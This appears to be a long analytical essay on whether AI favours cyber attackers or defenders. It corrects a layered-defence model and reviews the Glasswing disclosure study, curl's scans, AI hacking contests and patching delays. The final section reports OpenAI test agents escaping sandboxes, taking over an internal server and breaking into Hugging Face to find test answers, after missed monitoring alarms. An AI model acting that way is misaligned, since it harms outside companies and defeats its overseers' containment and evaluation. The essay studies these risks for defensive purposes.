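Suppose each layer of a defence is weak and fails 43% of the time. Ten layers still have a 99.9% chance of holding off five attempts. If attackers make five million attempts, a million times as many, the defender needs 27 layers to hold them off equally well, which is less than triple the original number.

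Attackers might also learn. In Lohn's fuller model, a layer stays open to an attacker who has broken it. But defenders may notice any attempt, and if they do, they remove the attacker and repair everything. His example has 100,000 attackers and 15 layers. Each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking the current layer and a 5% chance of being noticed.

Lohn reasons that an attacker fails 19 times on average before breaking a layer, and so 285 times before breaking all 15. The chance that all 285 failures go unnoticed is $0.95^{285} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-7}$. With 100,000 attackers, the chance of at least one breach is about 4.4%, which Lohn reports as less than 5%.

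The arithmetic is right, but the method gives every attacker average luck. Breaches come from the lucky ones, who break some layers after only a few attempts and so give defenders little chance to notice. Let $q$ be the chance that defenders notice an attempt. Averaging over all the possible numbers of failures $j$, the chance of breaking one layer unnoticed is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} p\,(1-p)^j (1-q)^j = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-q)} = \frac{0.05}{0.0975} \approx 0.513.$$

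Lohn's shortcut gives $0.95^{19} \approx 0.377$ for the same layer, instead of 0.513. Over 15 layers, using 0.513 makes one attacker's chance of getting through about a hundred times higher, at $0.513^{15} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-5}$. With 100,000 attackers, that means about 4.5 breaches on average and about a 99% chance of at least one, whereas the shortcut gives a chance of less than 5%.

Coin tosses give nearly the same result, because at each layer the attacker is about as likely to break through as to get caught. Someone who tosses a coin 15 times has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of getting all heads, so if 100,000 people try, a few will probably succeed. Lohn's formula leaves out the possibility that defenders notice the attempt that succeeds, but including it lowers the chance of a breach only to about 87%.

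The defender needs 22 layers, not 15, to bring the risk below 5%. Lohn's main conclusion survives, because one more layer roughly offsets a doubling in the number of attackers. But he also finds that doubling the layers, the difficulty of each layer or the rate of detection would each cut the risk to about $10^{-8}$. The corrected model doesn't treat them alike:

| Change to the defence | Lohn's formula | Corrected for luck |
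|---|---|---|
| None (15 layers, 5% break, 5% notice) | 4.4% | 99% |
| 30 layers | about $10^{-8}$ | 0.02% |
| Each layer twice as hard to break | about $10^{-8}$ | 0.9% |
| Defenders notice twice as often | about $10^{-8}$ | 1.2% |

The corrected formula also suggests how much a better AI helps each side. If the attackers' AI becomes twice as good at breaking layers, the defender needs 39 layers instead of 22. If the attackers double in number instead, the defender needs only 23. If the attackers' AI becomes twice as good and the defender's AI also notices attempts twice as often, 23 layers are again enough, because the ratio of $p$ to $q$ is mostly what matters at each layer. If the defender's AI doubles its detection rate and the attackers do not improve, 14 are enough. This is one of the better theoretical reasons to expect a newer AI to help against a frozen one.

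But these results depend on layers failing independently, and real ones may not. The missing check on the clinic's website, for example, lets an intruder past every other layer. If one attacker in 10,000 knows such a route, about ten in a crowd of 100,000 do, and extra layers won't stop them. If a clinic used the same AI to run all 22 layers, they might all have the same blind spots.

Attackers have a similar problem, since copies of one AI tend to act alike and one defence may stop them all. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their working copy of a project the same name. Lohn's model also leaves out an effect that helps defenders, which is that a repair made after one intrusion can shut out other attackers who had found the same hole.

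### What tilts the balance in software

Lohn's paper on the balance collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. One argument for attackers is that they need to succeed only once, and one for defenders is that attackers must get through every defence. Both can be true of the same network. A hospital's network, for example, may have many entry points, each with several layers of defence behind it.

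The number of ways into a system matters more as attacks get cheaper. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, estimates that an attack with AI costs between $50 and $10,000, depending on the model, according to ABA Banking Journal's *BIS* (2026). The bank concludes that cheaper attacks can shift the balance towards offence even if both sides adopt frontier AI at the same pace, because defenders have to protect all their systems. It also expects defenders to need more computing power as attacks become more frequent.

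Lohn's 100,000 attacks would cost $5 million at $50 each, which a successful criminal group could afford, and $1 billion at $10,000 each. A target with many independent layers of defence can cancel this difference in price by adding a few more, but the difference may well be decisive for a small clinic with one password between the internet and its records.

Defenders also have to be more reliable than attackers, since a failed repair can break the system it was meant to protect. Large organisations therefore test changes and require approval, and Lohn counts both defenders' need for reliability and their bureaucracy among the attackers' advantages. A better AI would make fewer mistakes, but that alone wouldn't remove the approval process.

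Defenders know their own systems and can change them. They can read the source code, search a program for flaws before anyone else has a copy, and watch what happens on their own network. A defensive AI can ask an employee whether she really logged in at 3 a.m. Defenders can also slow attackers down, for example by locking an account after several wrong passwords, so an AI that thinks a thousand times faster doesn't get a thousand times as many guesses.

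Some of this advantage may be shrinking. The study of Windows found its 116 flaws by working from binaries, the form of a program that a computer runs, instead of the source code that people write. This suggests that keeping source code secret protects a program less than it used to. It is harder for an attacker to make up for lacking access to logs and staff.

The most lasting help for defenders may come from software that people can prove correct. A developer writes down a rule, such as that the program never reads memory it doesn't own, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program always obeys it. Researchers did this in 2009 for seL4, the small core of an operating system. If the proof and its assumptions are sound, no attacker can find a flaw that breaks the rule, however capable its AI is. In the toy inequality, $k$ for such flaws is so far below zero that the lead no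 longer matters.

A proof covers only the rules people wrote down. If nobody thought to write that patients may see only their own letters, a clinic's website could pass every check and still leak the letters. Buterin made the same exception for flaws that come from misunderstanding what people want. Proofs are also laborious, and most software in use today has none.

Lohn concludes that the cyber domain has too many aspects for a single answer on whether AI will help attack or defence. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues also describe it as uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of automated bug-finding was ambiguous too, though they were more hopeful about the long run.

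### Why biology is different

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work, but their four conditions help show why biology may not follow the pattern of software. A defender who finds a software flaw can write a patch that removes it, but after a biologist discovers that a virus would spread easily, people still need a vaccine or treatment, which takes far longer to develop and distribute than a patch. Publishing the discovery may even help an attacker. Better AI on both sides could therefore keep helping attackers, without ever reaching a point where defenders start to gain, as they do in software.

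The 100 flaws in the example dwindle as the defender patches them, but there are far too many possible pathogens for anyone to prepare for each one. An older AI might therefore succeed with a pathogen that the newer defending AI could also have designed.

In other ways, defence is easier in biology. An attacker needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and can't make 100,000 attempts at $50 each. Partial protection also works better. Blocking a little over two-thirds of infections, with measures such as Buterin's air filters, ends an outbreak in which each infected person would otherwise infect three others, whereas a defender who patches two-thirds of 100 software flaws has almost certainly left an opening for a competent attacker. A capable defensive AI would probably do more good by making such general measures cheap than by trying to guess what an older AI might design.

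## Tests of whether the more capable side wins

The models of the offence-defence balance predict when a better AI should help a defender, but they don't test whether it does. Most evidence from practice comes from software, because break-ins and repairs leave public records and researchers can stage contests without hurting anyone. The largest test so far uses Project Glasswing, which gave a few large companies access to Claude Mythos Preview before others had a model as good at finding software flaws.

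### How Mosk studied Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026 with 12 named partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, and IBM joined in May. The partners used the model to search their own software and open-source projects for flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used the launch to study what a better AI did for these 13 firms and for the people attacking their products.

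Mosk, who works at Queen Mary University of London, collected 177,104 vulnerabilities that became public between January 2024 and October 2026. Nearly all of them have a CVE identifier, the standard label for a publicly known flaw. He assigned each vulnerability to the firms whose products it affects. His main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to makers of cheap routers. Anthropic doesn't serve companies under Chinese control, so none of them could ever get the model. They did have Chinese AI models, which were several months behind at hacking, so Mosk was comparing defenders who had the best AI with defenders who had a weaker one.

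His method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. If $N_{it}$ is the number of flaws that firm $i$ disclosed in month $t$, then

$$\log(1 + N_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\, G_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ captures lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft having far more products than a router maker, and $\delta_t$ captures whatever affects every firm in a given month. $G_{it}$ is 1 once firm $i$ has Mythos Preview and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ measures the effect of access. The last term is noise. Mosk fitted this equation to data from the six months on either side of the launch.

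He estimates $\beta$ at 0.784. Since $e^{0.784} \approx 2.19$, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms'. The average Glasswing firm had been disclosing 29 flaws a month, so this is roughly 36 more a month.

Mosk tested other explanations for the rise. He found no effect when he moved the launch date a year earlier, and leaving out any one firm still gave an increase of between 100% and 140%. If China had tightened its rules on publishing flaws in 2026, a fall in Chinese disclosures would have made the Glasswing firms look better, but Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch. The Glasswing firms weren't clearing a backlog of old reports either, because the median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

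The extra flaws also seem to have been worth finding. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely without a password roughly doubled. Flaws that take an understanding of what the software is for, like the missing check on the clinic's website, rose about as much as memory errors, which an AI can easily confirm because the program crashes. The firms' own teams went from finding about 4 flaws a month per firm to 32.

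### How much of the rise was due to Mythos

The 120% figure probably overstates the effect of Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled firms from all its models since September 2025, so they also had no access to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When Mosk allowed for a separate effect from February onwards, the effect of Mythos Preview fell to 0.486, or about 63%.

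Mosk's other comparison group is 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Adobe, Intel and Oracle, that weren't among the 13. Some of the 26 may have been among the unnamed organisations that joined Glasswing on 2 June, so he ends this comparison in May. Over those first two months, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 40% relative to this group, but the evidence that this wasn't due to chance is weaker.

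The gains were also uneven. Google's monthly disclosures rose from 70 before the launch to 267 in April and May, but Apple's rose only from 56 to 59. Oracle's rose from about 28 before the launch to more than 700 from June to September. Oracle may have received Mythos Preview in June or found other tools that worked equally well.

Whether Mythos Preview or the wider set of American models produced the gain, defenders with better AI found and fixed more flaws than defenders with worse AI. But their opponents were attackers, not Huawei, and finding more flaws is only a win if it leaves attackers with fewer to exploit.

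### Whether attackers did worse

To find out, Mosk used two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, one from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and a larger one from the security firm VulnCheck. He calculated the share of each firm's disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month and within three months, and the share that they were already exploiting at the time of disclosure. For the Glasswing firms, he found these changes:

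| Share of disclosed flaws exploited | Relative to Chinese firms | Relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Fell 0.9 points from 1.4% | Fell 0.6 points from 1.6% (may be chance) |
| Within three months | Fell 0.8 points from 1.7% (may be chance) | Fell 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Already exploited at disclosure | Fell 0.8 points from 1.2% | Fell 0.9 points from 1.4% |

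The starting shares differ between the columns because the comparisons cover different periods. The shares fell by between a third and 70%, which at first glance looks like good news for defenders.

However, a firm can lower the share without preventing any attacks. Suppose a firm discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. The firm then gets a better AI and discloses another 1,200 flaws that no attacker would have used. Attackers still exploit 14, but the share is now $14/2{,}200 \approx 0.64\%$. This drop of 0.76 percentage points is most of the 0.92-point drop that Mosk measured, but the firm's customers are no safer.

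Mosk also counts the exploited flaws. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. This count didn't change detectably compared with the 26 non-Chinese firms. He concludes that the lower share of flaws exploited "reflects dilution".

The fall in the share of zero-days has a similar explanation. Many zero-days become public because someone detects an attack and works out which flaw the attacker used. Flaws that a company finds by scanning its own code do not come to light this way. So as a company scans more, zero-days make up a smaller share of its disclosures, even if attackers have as many as before.

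The count is also too imprecise to show that nothing changed. By Mosk's standard errors, the number of flaws exploited within three months could have fallen by two-thirds or risen by almost two-fifths. He writes that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks. The three-month count does, but the one-month count is too imprecise to rule it out.

Some of this looseness arises because the Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month. Mosk would have expected about eight in the two months of access that the count covers. A halving to four would have been hard to distinguish from chance, because a steady rate of four a month gives four or fewer in two months about one time in ten.

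### What the flat count means

The count may have stayed flat because defenders found flaws that attackers would have reached later, so the benefit has yet to appear. Mosk thinks zero-days should fall only after a delay, since before the launch attackers had probably already developed most of the ones they used between April and September. If he is right, the count should start to fall as attackers run out of those.

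A less hopeful reading is that attackers have more flaws than they can use. Mosk finds some support for this. Public exploit code for the Glasswing firms' flaws, much of which researchers write as demonstrations, rose by about two-thirds, in line with disclosures. A widely used scoring system also rated the extra flaws just as likely to be exploited as earlier ones, though its early scores depend largely on how dangerous a flaw looks. But attacks didn't keep pace. Attackers with limited time would choose the most profitable flaws and ignore the rest, so fixing flaws would do little to reduce attacks until defenders fixed the most profitable ones.

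The flat count is evidence against the fear that doubling the number of disclosures would cause a wave of attacks. Every disclosure tells attackers where to look, and many users are slow to install patches, but Mosk found no sign of such a wave in the first three months.

His data also don't show which AI the attackers used, or whether they used any, so he can't compare a newer defensive model with an older hostile one. They show when a vendor publishes a fix but not when a clinic installs it. Anthropic chose the firms, so they may have been better placed than others to make use of the model.

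The Chinese comparison has its own weakness in measuring attacks. Attackers exploit Chinese products about as often as those of most other firms, but the evidence appears a median of 175 days after the flaw becomes public, compared with the same day for the Glasswing firms. In the year around the launch, the catalogues list only eight Chinese flaws that attackers exploited within three months, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms. Because there are so few cases and only 13 firms in the treated group, Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share suggestive, not established.

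Outside researchers who are paid to find flaws in companies' products may also have shifted their attention. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. Some of this shift may have started earlier, as Mosk notes, but it suggests that the benefits spread beyond the firms with access. Attackers could similarly move to companies whose defenders have weaker AI. That would harm those companies and make the Glasswing firms look safer in the comparison than their own improvement justified.

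### Why Mythos found so little in curl

Developers of the open-source project curl were much less impressed with the same model. Curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, and it runs in billions of phones, cars, televisions and servers. In May 2026, somebody with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's code, about 176,000 lines, and sent the results to its lead developer, as Daniel Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl up 2026 summary*.

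The scan reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team agreed with one, which they rated as low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been primarily marketing, and he saw no evidence that it found flaws in a more advanced way than earlier tools.

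Stenberg says he can speak only for curl. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes there in the previous eight to ten months, so weaker models had already found the easier flaws before Mythos Preview searched the code. Curl was also scanned only once, by someone outside the project, whereas the Glasswing firms' own staff had months to learn how to use the model. Stenberg's result is therefore compatible with Mosk's. A newer AI may find many new flaws in code that nobody has examined closely, but few in code that dozens of people and several older AIs have already searched.

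Even so, Mythos Preview didn't find everything. In late May, Stenberg expected curl to reach about 30 published vulnerabilities for the year by the end of June. By November, 81 had been confirmed for 2026, according to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, so about 50 came to light later. Some of these may be in code written after the scan, but probably not all. An attacker with a weaker model and more patience could have found some of them too. They might not have been much use, though, because as of May, curl had had no flaw rated above medium since October 2023.

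In November, curl joined a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. Stenberg doesn't know which model it uses. The service reported 45 vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, so a defender who applied every suggested patch automatically would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

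Stenberg still recommends these tools. He thinks AI is significantly better at finding security flaws than traditional code analysers, and that a project which doesn't use it gives attackers time to find flaws its developers missed. But he disputes the claim that one model is far better than the others. If he is right about that, a lead of a few months matters less in well-tested software than the benchmark scores suggest.

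### Contests between live attackers and defenders

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, could watch an attacker and a defender at work on the same machine, which Mosk and Stenberg could not. They staged 23 contests on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. Each contest gave two teams identical Linux machines with the same hidden vulnerability. A team had 15 minutes to protect its own machine while breaking into the other.

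Each team had two AI agents, one attacking and one defending, and all of them ran on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. The defending agent had the administrator's password for its machine, while the attacking agent started with only its target's network address. Teams scored up to 300 points for stealing "flags", files that prove how deep an intruder got, and up to 200 for keeping their own services running.

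In 46 attempts, the attacking agents got into the other machine 13 times (28.3%), and the defending agents patched at least one vulnerability 25 times (54.3%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.019$).

A real defender also has to keep the machine working. When Balassone and colleagues counted a defense as successful only if the defender patched a flaw and kept every service available throughout, the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9%. When they also required that no intruder got in, it fell to 15.2%. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

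The defenders lost their advantage because they broke their own machines. They often changed settings that weren't vulnerable, such as those for remote login, and people sometimes had to redirect them. In the match records, 14 of the 25 teams that patched something lost points for downtime, compared with 7 of the 21 that patched nothing. Stolen flags decided only one of the 11 matches that had a winner. In the other ten, the team whose services stayed up more won.

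The match records also show that patching one flaw did not guarantee a machine's safety. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines on which the defender had patched a flaw, and into 5 of the 21 on which it had patched nothing. Patching can't have made the machines easier to enter, so some machines probably had obvious flaws that both agents found, and the attacker either got in before the patch or got in another way. Both sides ran the same model, so they would be expected to find the same flaws.

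Balassone and colleagues present their results as evidence against the claim that AI gives attackers an advantage, but the evidence is thin. Finding no significant difference between 28.3% and 23.9% doesn't show that attack and defence are equally easy. With only 46 attempts on each side, the true gap could be as wide as 22 points in the attackers' favour or 14 points in the defenders'. The result also depends on what counts as winning. If the defender patched nothing, the defence counts as a failure even when the machine stayed up and nobody broke in, which its owner would consider a good outcome.

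The defenders had full control of their machines from the start, as real defenders usually do. The attackers had only 15 minutes, whereas a real attacker could come back the next day. This limit may explain why just one attacker gained full control of a machine. The agents were also fairly weak by late-2026 standards, and a newer model might be much better at patching a flaw without breaking anything else.

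Both sides ran the same model, so the lead $d - a$ in the toy inequality $d - a > k$ was zero. The contests therefore estimate $k$, the attacker's head start. If patching alone counts as success, $k$ seems to be negative, which favours the defender. If the services must also keep running, $k$ is near zero and could be positive or negative. A newer defensive AI would probably gain most by making fewer careless repairs, a skill that tests of exploit-building don't measure.

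### The AI Cyber Challenge

The most impressive results for automatic repair come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which nobody was attacking. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, teams had to build fully autonomous systems that use language models to find and patch flaws in real software written in C and Java.

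For the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source projects. The seven finalists' systems searched 54 million lines of code and together found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). So they found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%. DARPA describes the 68% as the share of discovered flaws that the teams patched, but that share is 80% (43 of 54).

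At the semi-final a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The final's results were a large improvement, although the software and tasks differed between the rounds. In the final, the systems did about as well on Java projects as on C projects, whereas in the semi-final they had done best on C.

The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each successful task cost about $152. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models over the whole final, including $82,000 on the models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

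The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java projects and six in C. They provided patches for 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. Planted flaws may be easier to repair than flaws that have survived years of use, but six cases in C are too few to show how much easier.

The final showed that AI could already handle much of the routine work of defence in 2025. It is weaker evidence about whether defenders would beat attackers, because no attackers took part. The seven teams' patches combined left 20 of the 63 planted flaws open, and an attacker who found any one of those might have got in. Patches that arrive in 45 minutes would give an attacker very little time, but only if someone installs them just as quickly.

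### Newer defenders against older attackers

Most tests of AI hacking leave out the defender. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre ran publicly available models against a simulated company network. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of the attack as the best model from eighteen months earlier, at about £65 an attempt. Mosk notes that on AISI's 32-step range, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Newer attackers clearly do better than older ones against the same unattended network.

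Nobody was defending AISI's network, though, and the National Cyber Security Centre found that current models' attacks are fairly easy to detect. An AI watching the network might have stopped many of these attacks early, even if it was no newer than the attacker. But an attacker that expected to be watched might have been harder to detect.

There is some direct evidence that defenders are safer when they are more capable than their attackers. In 2025, researchers tested more than 600 pairs of language models by having one model try to talk the other into breaking its safety rules. The success rate dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

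Few experiments have set a newer defensive AI against an older hostile one on a live network. The format that Balassone and colleagues used could test this with a small change. The attacking agents would all run an older model, and the defending agents would run either that model or its successor. If the newer defenders reduced break-ins while keeping their services up, that would directly support the premise that newer defensive systems can beat older hostile ones. Swapping the models would show how much worse the defenders do when the attacker has the newer one.

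Such an experiment would need to be larger than the original. Suppose attackers get into 28% of machines when their own generation defends, and 18% when a newer one does. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 280 machines in each group, six times as many as Balassone and colleagues had altogether. At two machines a match, the two groups would take 280 matches of 15 minutes, or about 70 hours. Longer matches would be more realistic, because an attacker with only 15 minutes can't wait for the defender to make a mistake.

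## Whether defences arrive in time

In the AI Cyber Challenge, the finalists' systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, but the contest did not require anyone to install the patches on a working network, such as a hospital's. Whether defenders can win before a hostile AI does irreversible harm depends on how long every step takes, from the start of the attack to the last repair. A better AI shortens some of those steps much more than others.

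### Three delays

A defender has to notice the attack or the flaw behind it, devise a remedy, and install the remedy everywhere that needs it. If these steps take $T_n$, $T_r$ and $T_i$ days, and each starts when the last one ends, the total delay is

$$T = T_n + T_r + T_i.$$

Suppose the company that wrote the clinic's software knows about a flaw, needs 14 days to write a fix, and then waits 30 days for customers to install it. The delay is 44 days. An AI that writes fixes ten times faster cuts the 14 days to 1.4, so the delay falls to 31.4 days, only 29% shorter. Even an AI that wrote the fix instantly would leave 30 days. If customers installed updates twice as fast, the delay would fall to 29 days without any help from AI. Speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

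AI helps most with noticing problems and writing updates, because it can read code and activity logs much faster than people can. Installing an update depends more on the customer. A clinic, for example, has to check that the update works with its other software, find an hour when the doctors can do without their records, and perhaps replace a computer that is too old for the update. A better AI could run the checks, but the clinic would still have to buy any new computer it needed.

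Attackers have delays too, and AI is shortening them. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. If they need 20 days to turn that information into an exploit, a clinic that takes 30 days to install the patch is exposed for 10 days. If AI lets them do it in 2 days, the same clinic is exposed for 28. Ament and colleagues' experiment, in which GLM-5.3 built attacks on Firefox from public fixes for about $1,000 each, suggests that this is already happening. Most copies of Firefox update themselves within days, but much of a clinic's software doesn't.

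### The backlog in open-source software

Mythos Preview produced a clear example of fast discovery and slow repair in spring 2026. Besides giving the model to its Glasswing partners, Anthropic used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Techzine reported these totals in May:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings by the model | 23,019 |
| Findings the model rated high or critical severity | 6,202 |
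| Findings that independent security firms had checked | 1,752 |
| High- or critical-severity flaws disclosed to the projects | 530 |
| Disclosed flaws that the projects had patched | 75 |

The projects had patched 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. The main problem was that people had to check each report, pass it on and repair the flaw, and a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its disclosures. False alarms were a smaller problem, since the security firms confirmed about 90% of the findings they checked.

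This snapshot probably makes the projects look slower than they were, because some of the 530 reports must have been only days old. Organisations with paid staff did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found during testing of Firefox 150, and business customers of another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. The backlog is worst where a few volunteers maintain code that millions of people use.

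None of these figures includes installation time, which can be years. WannaCry, a worm that spread in 2017 through a flaw Microsoft had already patched, still appears in traffic to newly connected servers, according to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*.

### Organisations that lag behind

Some organisations install defences so slowly that it hardly matters how good the newest AI is. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them trailing-edge organisations. They run old software, have few security staff and are slow to apply patches. (The term is unrelated to trailing systems, which are hostile AIs that keep upgrading.) Murphy and Stone contrast them with companies such as Google, which spend heavily on security and can change it quickly.

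They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release. Only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had trained staff in security during the previous year. A firm without an update policy may still have computers that update themselves, and a firm with one may ignore it. But judging by these figures, the 30 days in the example do not seem unusually slow.

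Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of skilled criminals has protected these firms more than their own defences have. If robbing the clinic takes $5,000 worth of a hacker's time and brings in $1,000, nobody bothers. If an AI can do the same job for $100, somebody probably will. The clinic's managers may have been right to spend little on security while attacks were expensive, and they may not notice that this has changed until someone robs them. Murphy and Stone expect such firms to invest more only after attacks have done substantial damage.

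This also limits the optimistic part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which defenders gain once both sides invest enough. A defender who doesn't respond to growing attacks never reaches that point. The clinic still gets some protection when Apple or Google makes its products safer. It could also move its patients' letters to a service that a competent company runs and patches, which would remove the clinic's own delay in installing patches for that system. But many organisations also run software made only for them, which no large company will patch.

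### Why defenders can't use AI as freely

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued more broadly in September 2026 that AI helps attackers more than defenders (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or doesn't, but defensive work often has no such signal. If nothing bad happens after a change to the clinic's firewall, the change may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack to stop.

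Chismon shares Lohn's view that defenders have to be more reliable than attackers, and concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. The contests that Balassone and colleagues staged support him, since their defending agents lost most of their points by breaking their own machines. Human review adds a fourth delay, which a faster AI doesn't shorten.

Martin also reports evidence that seems to count against Chismon. Since June, when the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months, software makers have issued patches at record rates, and no comparable rise in attacks has appeared. Mosk's count of exploited flaws at the Glasswing firms was also flat.

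But patching at record rates doesn't refute Chismon, because a software maker can usually test whether a patch works before anyone depends on it. His argument applies better to the clinic, which has to install the patch and decide what to do about an intruder. The absence of a rise in attacks is better evidence against him, but it may be because defenders are keeping up or because most criminals haven't adopted AI yet. If the second is right, it is weak evidence of what will happen once they do.

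Chismon suggests that defenders start by using AI for low-risk jobs, such as summarising intelligence for analysts, and judge each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which covers its joint work with the NCSC, is more hopeful and describes how AI could help harden systems and detect threats faster. Mistakes in those jobs are often easy to correct. Chismon warns that organisations shouldn't wait for autonomous defence, because nobody has yet made it safe enough to rely on.

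### Cyber Shield and its doubters

In July 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out plans for a national system in which "red" agents look for weaknesses and "blue" agents defend against attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. The agency's main reason was speed, since some tasks that once took attackers weeks now take minutes.

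The planned agents would work on all three delays. They would scan important British internet addresses for exposed flaws, find and mitigate vulnerabilities faster than people can, and share what they learn between organisations. They would also block malicious websites and networks across the country. This blocking is promising because it avoids much of the installation delay. If an internet provider blocks the server that an attacker uses to control hijacked computers, the clinic gets some protection without installing anything.

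Security professionals welcomed the plan but doubted that it would work at the promised speed. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, Michael Adjej of the security firm Illumio says that old infrastructure and patching timelines will prevent most organisations from defending themselves at machine speed, and that public bodies may struggle to pay for it. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asks whether anyone will act on the flaws the agents find, a concern that the open-source backlog supports.

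Michael Jepson, who runs attack tests at CybaVerse, says his teams often find weak passwords, poorly enforced two-factor authentication and badly configured systems, and that an AI agent wouldn't flag many of these failures. He may be underrating future agents, since a program could probably check for a wrong setting. But an agent can't easily tell that the clinic's receptionists share one password because logging in separately takes too long.

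### The case against fighting AI with AI

Marcus Hutchins, who writes MalwareTech and stopped WannaCry in 2017, thinks it is a mistake to answer fast AI attacks with fast AI defenders. Companies rely on a security operations centre, a team that watches for alarms, and vendors now sell AI to do its job faster. Hutchins objects that the team handles only the first step. After an alarm, somebody has to check it, declare an incident, decide on a response and carry it out, which can take days.

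The security company CrowdStrike reported that attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first entry to the next step into the network. The fastest took 27 seconds. Hutchins points out that if removing the intruder takes 30 minutes, even an AI that recognises the attack in a millisecond is too late against an average attacker. The average had been falling since 2021, before generative AI was widely available, so he doesn't think AI explains the trend.

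He prefers defences that don't depend on reacting faster than the attacker. Windows can keep stored passwords where an intruder can't reach them, a network can stop most computers from connecting to one another, and every machine can have a different administrator password. When an alarm is rarely false, such as one for password theft, ordinary software can immediately cut off the computer and lock the account. The defender can reverse both steps later, but can't undo the theft of the whole network's data.

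Here he disagrees with Chismon, who wants a person to weigh each action. One of Chismon's own tests, reversibility, partly reconciles their views. Locking one employee out for an hour does little harm and is easy to undo, so software can do it without asking. Installing an untested patch on the clinic's main database may be hard to undo, so a person should approve it first.

Hutchins concedes that a faster response lowers attackers' chances if it stays accurate. His weakest evidence is about cost. He calculates that a successful takeover of AISI's older range with Mythos Preview cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several human hackers. GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken over the harder Zero Energy range for a median of $168, with no defenders present. If that lower cost carries over even partly to real networks, AI attacks may not stay as rare as he says they are. His advice to prevent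 attacks would then matter more, because there would be more attacks that defenders might not stop in time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of AI agents breaking into a company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol in sandboxes, which are computers meant to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out, and some broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

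OpenAI's technical report gives most of these dates. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the dates of the first and last contacts with Hugging Face.

| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a forbidden message board and reaching the internet | Missed warning |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and the staff on call let the test continue | Missed warning |
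| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server, repairs it and restarts the tests | Partial containment |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Attack |
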